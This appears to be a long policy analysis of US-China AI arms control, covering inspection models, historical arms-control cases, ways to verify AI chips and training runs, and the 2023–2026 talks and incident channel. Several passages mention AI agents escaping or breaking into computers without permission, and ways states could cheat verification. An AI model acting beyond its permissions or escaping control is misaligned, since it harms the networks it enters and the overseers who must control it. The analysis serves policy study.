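E is what the inspecting state could get from a conflict with its rival after inspecting it. The right side is everything the two states have to divide, now and in future, at a value of 1 per period. The left side takes this period's 1 and adds what each state could get by abandoning the bargain, the inspecting state by attacking or arming and the other by expelling the inspectors and then arming. If the left side is larger, no bargain can satisfy both states. In the example with the 40 percent chance of success, let P be 6 and let the inspecting state expect 10 from a conflict without inspections. Inspections can then raise that 10 to about 11 and still leave room for a bargain. If they would raise it further, the other state can't safely admit the inspectors.

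In the model, even rivals with no shared fear could always agree to limit their weapons if inspections revealed nothing except cheating. This holds however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly the victim can respond. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheats gets no more than it would have got by arming without a deal, and a deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race.

AI fits the model imperfectly because the model treats arming as an expense that brings only power, while training a powerful AI system may also produce medicines and profits. A state that gives these up in a deal may save little or nothing on balance, and even perfect inspections will not help if restraint brings no gain.

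### Battleships, tremors and a factory gate

Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies, although their conferences discussed all three. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns, since it would soon learn of a new ship from spies or the press. A navy might hide a little extra tonnage, but not enough to matter. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore did not provide for inspections.

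Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. The Allies knew inspectors could check for this, because they had supervised German disarmament after 1918. But Britain would not accept inspectors itself, because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the Admiralty relied on keeping them secret. Inspections would have revealed the shortage to France, which might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The Americans worried about what Japanese inspectors might learn about the defences of the Philippines.

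Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for the idea that governments chose warships because they were offensive weapons. Each government tended to argue that the weapons it relied on were defensive.

In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted on-site inspections in principle, but the United States wanted more of them than the Soviet Union would allow. Other countries could detect explosions in the air by their fallout, but their instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site of a doubtful tremor.

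Suppose there were 50 doubtful tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Five inspections at random sites would have a 10 percent chance of finding it, and ten would have a 20 percent chance. But ten inspections would also give foreigners twice as many trips around Soviet territory. A secret paper for the American arms control agency concluded in 1963 that Moscow mainly feared the inspectors would find targets for an attack on its forces. Moscow also objected to having an authority on its soil that it did not control.

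The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the number of inspections, so the treaty they signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left out underground tests. Both wanted to stop testing, but Washington worried more about missing a violation and Moscow more about exposing its forces. The United States also sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted at home, confident that the Soviets would refuse.

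In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missile forces and again asked for inspectors, and the Soviet Union again refused. By the time of SALT I, satellites could count missile silos, and the United States dropped its demand for inspectors. The negotiators also switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could see.

Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites, but *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives more weight to the overlap between Soviet space rockets and missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, but by the end of the decade it was putting its missiles in silos. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union well behind. All these obstacles shrank at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

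The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. The United States first demanded access at any time to any place connected with missiles. As agreement came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. They nicknamed the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it might have let the Soviets into a breakfast cereal factory.

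Compliance was hard to check because the Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 missile in the same plant as the permitted SS-25, and the two had identical first stages. So American engineers built a scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's closed canister. It could show that a missile was banned while revealing little about a permitted one. The Soviets still watched it closely, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

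Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk. In August 1986 the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the army's divisions in Europe were. The politicians outvoted him. They had decided that the generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

### Where AI belongs among dual-use technologies

A scanner at a gate works for missiles because missiles leave through the gate and have no civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and scored each on two scales. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy, which affects how much else an inspector might learn.

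| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

The bottom right corner is the "dead zone", where states need close inspections but can't risk allowing them. The one agreement found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Nuclear power falls outside the dead zone. A plant that enriches uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, but inspectors at such a plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

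A technology can move into the dead zone as its military and civilian uses become harder to tell apart and more widespread. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what they were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses both relied on satellites. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, but all three failed. During the talks, the Soviets kept asking for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

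Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI in their 24 cases because they left out technologies that mainly enhance other weapons. They apply their theory to AI only in their conclusion, where they put it in the dead zone. They are right about most uses of AI. Dodge and Hochberg note that a single model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, with no change that an inspector could see. AI is also deeply embedded. One data centre may hold hospital records, military plans and the model itself, which is often its owner's most valuable secret.

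But a treaty about loss of control would not need to separate military from civilian AI, since a commercial laboratory can lose control of a system as easily as an army can. It could limit every training run above a certain size, so inspectors would only have to measure size. Large training runs are easier to recognise than most uses of AI because they use thousands of specialised chips for several months. However, they take place at sites that hold many other secrets, so they belong near warships and aircraft in the table.

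This escape from the dead zone has two problems. First, limiting all large training runs might do too much economic damage. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but that the economic loss might have been too great. Second, as chips and algorithms improve, training runs that inspectors can find today may become small enough to hide. AI would then enter the dead zone, as satellites did.

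Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of technology. For example, governments could forbid certain attacks and watch for the damage. In November 2026 Trump and Xi reached an understanding of this kind, that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Udinmwen reports that neither side has explained how this will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Such rules make most inspections unnecessary, but violations come to light only after the harm is done. That may be too late for a severe loss of control, because a country may not recover from one as it can from many cyberattacks.

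### What inspectors could check

Two technical studies cover most of the proposals for checking what countries do with their AI chips: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The time estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart and assume that governments are determined to cooperate.

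| What to check | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| A register of chips, with inspectors to count them | How much computing power a country has declared, and where | Less than a year |
| Satellite images | New data centres and power lines, but not whether the chips inside are for AI | Less than a year |
| Cameras and gates at data centres | Whether anyone moves chips in or out | Less than two years |
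| Power use | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps on what | Needs research, because a cheat could disguise training |
| Records of training runs | Whether the chips did the work their owner declared | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust |
| Security features inside chips | The fullest view of what the chips do | At least two years, and probably new chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possibly any violation | Ready, but nobody knows how reliable |

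The first task is to find the chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track them from the factory than search for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Tracking works better for new chips than for the millions that companies have already bought without any central record.

A hidden data centre might escape notice if it were small enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could detect a site with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. That estimate rests on a single analysis, and the paper acknowledges that researchers have hardly studied how a state might conceal such a site. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may soon be able to spread a large training run over several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*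 (2025), a draft treaty, borrows a rule from the ABM Treaty that lets each side monitor the other with its own satellites and other sensors and forbids either to interfere with the other's. Its drafters did not think this would catch every dangerous violation, so they added channels for insiders to report one.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. The owner could keep a record of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model at various stages. A separate computer would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and check that the results matched. It could give the inspectors only a yes or no, much as the scanner at the missile plant did. But both governments would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the computer, and the owner would have to load its most valuable secrets into it.

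Another method reveals even less to inspectors. Technicians could divide a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a very large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need a method soon. The slow connections might prevent some harmless uses, such as making videos, and a new training method could work despite them.

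Whistleblowers are the least technical source of evidence. Suppose 200 people work on a secret project, and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 63 percent. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.05 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 10 percent. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a state project would take an enormous risk, so relying on whistleblowers probably favours Beijing.

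Checking one thing very well does little good. A cheat can misreport a training run, run an undeclared one on declared chips, or use chips that nobody knows about. If inspectors would catch the first two 95 percent of the time and the third 30 percent of the time, a sensible cheat will use hidden chips. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent layers of checks. They think each of six layers could eventually be enough by itself, but that a state could probably get around the hardware-based ones until researchers solve a long list of problems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification can also help cheats.

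Governments could soon check where most large collections of chips are, but not what the chips are doing. That would let them verify a limit on the number of chips in declared data centres, but inspectors would need much deeper access to verify a ban on AI systems that design their successors. China's own regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, the analyst Poe Zhao says in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. But neither Chinese nor American law requires laboratories to give independent evaluators continuing access while they develop a model. Admitting the rival's experts would be a far bigger step for both countries than admitting independent evaluators.

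### Would Beijing sign in order to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would cheat, partly because they expect the two countries to enforce a treaty differently. American companies would obey it because American courts would uphold it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not comply. Since China is behind, a slowdown that bound only the United States would help China catch up.

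Disagreement about the danger is a serious problem for any deal that rests on trust. If Washington stopped training larger models in return for a Chinese promise it could not check, a Chinese government that thought the danger small would have a strong reason to break that promise. American openness makes the problem worse, because Beijing can learn a good deal about American laboratories from newspapers and court cases, while Washington would have to ask for inspections to learn as much about Chinese ones.

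The objection is weaker against a deal under which cheating would be detected early enough for the rival to respond. Coe and Vaynman already assume in their model that the arming state would arm if it could get away with it. It complies because its rival is likely to notice and respond. A country that secretly built a fleet of battleships in violation of the naval treaties would have had to start years before the ships could fight.

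Detecting a violation does not guarantee a response. In Dodge and Hochberg's best historical case, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that detects cheating will act on it, and both *How to Catch a GPU* and Baker and colleagues leave the response mostly to others. In an AI agreement, the simplest response would be to start racing again. That threat is credible only if the state that kept the deal still has its chips and researchers and can use them quickly.

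How quickly inspectors must detect a violation depends on the activity. If a forbidden training run takes six months and inspectors discover it after two, the rival has four months to react before it finishes. If the run takes three weeks, inspectors who need two months to discover it will find it only after the model is finished.

Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that inspectors could check anything useful, because computing time, models and talent can't be subject to "inspections or ceilings". But they want export controls strict enough to cover chips that have already left American hands, which would require much of the same tracking. They cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with lying about the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Large-scale smuggling would undermine both a chip register and export controls. They could fairly reply that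 leaky export controls still slow China down, whereas a leaky treaty would also slow the United States.

Their objection is strongest when cheating is quick and small in scale. A spy who steals a finished model can copy it in hours without building anything a satellite could photograph.

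## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2023

The understandings that the United States and China have reached on AI consist of promises to talk, promises to warn, and two statements about keeping people in charge of weapons. None of them limits what either side can build.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To start talks on AI | Announcement after the leaders met |
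| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreement | Meeting of officials |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Announcement after the leaders met |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start talks on AI again | Chinese announcement, American television interview |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Two separate texts in nearly the same words |
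| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in major military decisions | American television interview |

### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had not spoken for a year when they met in Woodside, California. AI was a small part of the meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Biden and Xi Strike Deals on Military Communications, Fentanyl, AI*. American officials thought the most important result was a Chinese promise to act against fentanyl. But the Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, so the idea of such a line predates the incidents of 2026.

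The Geneva talks the following May went badly. The Chinese delegation dismissed concerns about runaway AI and raised export controls instead. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan later said that Chinese officials found talk of extreme risks "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how AI was spreading through China's economy.

The two delegations may also have wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, that wanted specialised talks on safety. China saw the dialogue more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier talks on climate had done. A government with that aim can consider a meeting useful even if it produces no agreement on AI. It also has good reason to bring up export controls, which are part of what is unsettling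 the relationship.

Sullivan met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, that August, and the Chinese press release afterwards pointed to a second round of the AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. But no second round followed, and Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments went more than two years without one.

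At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the agreement "a breaking of the seal".

The agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control probably required neither side to change its plans, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine order a nuclear strike. It may also cover only that decision, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. In that case, an AI system could still interpret radar data as an incoming missile attack and advise a president who had ten minutes to respond. At the meeting where he and Biden reached the agreement,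 Xi also attacked American export controls, which Biden's team was urging its successors to keep.

### Beijing and Washington in 2026

The Trump administration showed little interest in AI talks until the spring of 2026. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing that May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he thought such talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". A few days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that China gave no date and that Washington had not issued a similar statement.

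Bessent wanted the talks to focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and thought they could begin in four to eight weeks. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. But according to Quartz (2026), Chinese officials still needed about a month in July to decide which ministries to send. They wanted technical rather than political talks.

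The first session took place in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent led the US side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Responsibility for the AI talks had moved from the security officials who went to Geneva to the officials who negotiate tariffs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry calling the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

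The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not on the agenda for AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Leaving them out may have made the talks easier. Beijing still wanted Washington to loosen the controls, but it could now press for that elsewhere in the same negotiation without derailing the discussion of safety.

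Besides a telephone line, the American side wanted something close to a shared threat assessment. Bessent spoke of "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he wanted to discuss protocols so that both governments could agree on the leading dangers, and he suggested uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as two of them.

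Trump was less interested. On the morning of the summit, he posted that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi, standing next to him, then called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observes that speakers at the UN Security Council had used almost the same words a day earlier, which let Beijing look like the responsible party.

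*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate accounts the two governments published of their agreement. In the White House version, the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. The Chinese version is almost identical but keeps the term AI, although the White House had announced that both leaders would use Trump's new name. Neither text names any risks, so both omit Bessent's common threats.

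The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Both sides described the wider relationship as one of "strategic stability", a phrase that has a precise meaning in nuclear arms control but a much looser one here. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Washington and Beijing define it differently. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University applies it to Taiwan, a usage that an American negotiator thinking of nuclear weapons would misunderstand.

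### The incident channel

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The channel would let either government alert the other directly to a serious incident, similar to the 1963 hotline.

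It is unclear which incidents would count as serious and what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent had spoken in September of national security incidents. Experts gave VOA different answers. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo's example, an agent getting into computers without permission, would set a lower bar. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

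Her distinction matters a lot for how the channel would work. A government has good reason to report an accident, as it would with a stray missile. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China, who favours a narrow agreement on incidents, warns that others could misread a malfunction as an attack. But a government will not announce an attack it ordered, and it could use the channel to pass the attack off as an accident.

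Suppose one country suffers 100 AI break-ins from the other. Eighty are accidents, and the other country's government ordered the remaining 20. If that government reports every accident and falsely describes half of its attacks as accidents, the victim gets 90 warnings, of which 80 are true. The ten break-ins without a warning are all attacks, so the victim is right to treat silence as a sign of guilt. Now suppose companies fail to tell their government about 24 of the accidents. The victim then gets no warning for 34 break-ins, 24 of which are accidents. If it still treats silence as a sign of guilt, it will be wrong about seven times in ten.

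A channel between governments depends on what companies tell their own governments. Triolo thinks both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold, and then probably assign technical staff. Bessent holds OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, "not a bunch of agents". That is sensible, but the prospect of liability could also discourage companies from reporting incidents.

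Even an honest government can find it awkward to report an accident, because a useful warning about an escaped model has to describe what the model can do. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is not clear whether the dialogue's planned November session in Shenzhen took place or whether anyone is staffing the channel yet. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

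### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented it as one of the trip's main achievements.

Bessent described the understanding in three ways, and they don't mean the same thing:

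1. Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
2. AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
3. Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first would cover a drone choosing between two trucks. The third might cover only the start of a campaign, after which machines could choose every target. As Udinmwen pointed out, the governments still have to decide what counts as major and how much a human has to do. Even an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in ten minutes is involved in some sense.

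The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That could include weapons, but it could equally refer to an AI agent acting on the internet without human control. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included the understanding.

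Bessent's account of the understanding could still be accurate, because China had already taken a similar position in public. In March a Defence Ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that humans must control all relevant weapon systems and warned that a future like the film *The Terminator* could come true, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. But he said this while accusing the United States of using its lead in AI to seek military dominance. When Bessent announced the understanding in an interview, he called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for cyberattacks. Each government can endorse human control out of concern about the other's AI.

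Neither country has shown much sign of giving up military automation. At the end of September, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. He supports clear limits but points out that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Without such scenarios, it is hard to say which decisions most need a human.

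Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" was even vaguer. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulation, though not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". When he met Xi and Vladimir Putin that week, the first time the three had met together, they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks, KJZZ reports.

### Chips and the American lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy these chips have been renting time on them in data centres outside China. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent was leading the AI talks with China while his department, the Treasury, tightened the controls that China most resents.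 China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump and spoke about AI safety.

The United States still allowed some chip sales to China. The best chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200. Bessent said they were ordering few H200s while China built up its own suppliers, which he thought were "probably many years behind". Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would not mind selling none.

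The two countries also quarreled over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. American officials and companies accused Chinese firms of systematically copying American models this way. The Chinese government called the accusation groundless and threatened to retaliate if the United States acted on it.

Trump's main argument against going further was that the United States leads China in AI. After the September summit, he said the lead was at least a year and perhaps two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, and he accused China of wanting to stop American progress. Other estimates are shorter, such as the seven months in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. If Trump is overestimating the lead, his mistake makes a deal harder under the threshold model.

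Xi said competition should be a race in which each side catches up with the other, not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser. This is a natural position for the leader of the country in second place. The Los Angeles Times reports that Beijing has often said it was behind to get easier terms, including in cybersecurity talks under Barack Obama. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks there has been little progress simply because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of September may be nearly all the two countries can agree on.

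### Wider declarations

Neither the United States nor China joined the broadest new declaration on AI safety that autumn, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign.

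Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, a position its Foreign Ministry repeated after the September summit, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China has also founded a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

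Pakistan, one of that body's founding members, told the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The complaint was about chip controls and resembles the one Chinese officials made in Geneva, so including more countries does not remove the disagreement about what the danger is.

### What the record tests

So far the United States and China have agreed only on measures that don't require them to agree about the danger. They can use the incident channel without agreeing on whose AI agents are more likely to go wrong. A rule that humans decide on nuclear use suits both a government that fears its own computers might fail and one that fears its rival will automate a first strike.

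Another explanation is that these measures required no sacrifice, and governments will agree to almost anything that requires none. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to look for a measure that also requires no sacrifice but does require the governments to agree about the danger. A joint statement naming loss of control as a serious threat would fit, since neither country would have to give up any chips. Bessent was asking for something like it in September, but the published texts mention only "risks and benefits". This is some evidence that disagreement alone was an obstacle, although five days was not long to negotiate a list.

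Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit". He is probably right that such a conversation is easy to hold, but the record since Geneva suggests that agreeing on an answer is much harder.

The timing is the best evidence for the view that the two governments' fears had to move closer together before they would take even this small step. In 2024 Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI, and no channel followed. In 2026, after Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed officials in both countries, the two governments agreed within months to set one up. But Xi apparently wanted a channel in 2023, and the Lima agreement came only six months after the failure in Geneva. A change of president and a truce in the trade war could also explain much of the difference.

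Stronger evidence against the reading would be if both governments accepted a limit that required sacrifice only after they had come to describe the danger in the same way. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing their most capable models, Washington delayed a new American one, and both gave loss of control as the reason, a shared threat assessment would look much more important than it does now. A failure of the channel could also be evidence against the reading. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing refused to believe Washington's claim that it was an accident, that would show that even a warning needs some prior agreement about what AI systems can do without orders.

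## Agreements between states that fear different things

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September only requires them to accept that one side could mistake an accident for an attack. More ambitious agreements depend on the two governments seeing more of the dangers the same way.

| Agreement | What the governments have to agree about |
|---|---|
| Warnings of incidents | One side could mistake an accident for an attack |
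| Rules of conduct | Certain acts are dangerous whoever commits them |
| Keeping capabilities from third parties | Which capabilities are too dangerous to spread, and to whom |
| Common safety tests | How to measure a danger, and which results are alarming |
| Limits on training | More powerful AI is dangerous enough to do without for a while |

This order is based on fear and is little guide to how easy an agreement would be to verify. Trades of different concessions have no fixed place in it. A government may accept a measure it sees no need for if it gets something else in return, so a trade can partly make up for disagreement about the danger.

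Warnings would work better if both governments meant the same thing by an AI incident. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests a common definition, with rules for how serious an incident must be before it is reported and what information goes to whom. Two governments could write this definition even if they disagreed completely about how likely runaway AI is. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would add regular exchanges in which each side describes how it assesses a particular danger and what it does about it. Neither side would have to give anything up, because these exchanges would not be negotiations, but each might keep quiet about gaps in its own precautions.

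### Rules for ships and rules for agents

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at sea and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, the day before SALT I. It set rules for how captains should behave. Ships watching a formation had to stay out of its way. Crews were not to practise attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. The two navies would meet every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail. The American navy wanted the Soviets to stop harassing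 its carriers, and the agreement also gave the Soviet navy recognition as an equal.

Collisions became rarer but did not stop. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because Moscow thought they had no right to pass through its territorial waters. Rules about how to behave at sea could not settle that dispute over the right of passage.

An agreement on AI between the United States and China might forbid either country's AI agents to enter the other's nuclear command and early-warning networks, and require each government to have an agent shut down when the other complains about it. Washington might want these rules because it fears that an American company's agents will escape again, and Beijing might want them because it fears an American attack. The two governments would not need to agree on which is more likely.

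The rule would be harder to apply than the naval one. A captain can identify another ship by its flag, but an AI agent in a computer network has no visible sign of nationality. Navies also give orders to their captains, whereas private companies run most AI agents. Yearly meetings could still help if both sides brought their records of suspicious break-ins and kept attending. The United States and China already have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, but in August 2022 China cancelled talks on maritime safety to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives.

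### Keeping dangerous capabilities from others

Rival states may agree to restrict other countries even when they cannot agree on limits for themselves. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to get them. In return, they receive help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate on disarmament.

Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) treats the regime mainly as a bargain between the superpowers. Each kept its own allies from getting the bomb, and both pressured other countries that wanted it. Each gave up the chance to strengthen its side with a nuclear-armed ally, and in return did not have to face new nuclear-armed allies on the other side.

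The bargain worked even when relations were poor. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, which confirmed the finding, and pressure from several governments stopped the test. South Africa then built six bombs without testing them.

For AI, the obvious third parties are terrorists and criminals. Knight and Singer (2026) argue for American and Chinese cooperation on these grounds in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay. They point out that someone could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid from Dalian, Dallas or Delhi, so neither country is safe just because its own models are. Tsinghua CISS also considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. In a separate commentary, Singer (2026) adds that some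 of the most useful precautions, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, would have to be global, and that the United States and China need to lay the foundation for them.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an arrangement closer to the nuclear treaty, in which an international agency would certify that a country regulates its most powerful AI systems properly, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could be easier to enforce than nuclear controls because fewer companies are involved. At least six manufacturers make each of the civilian goods on the main nuclear control list, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies.

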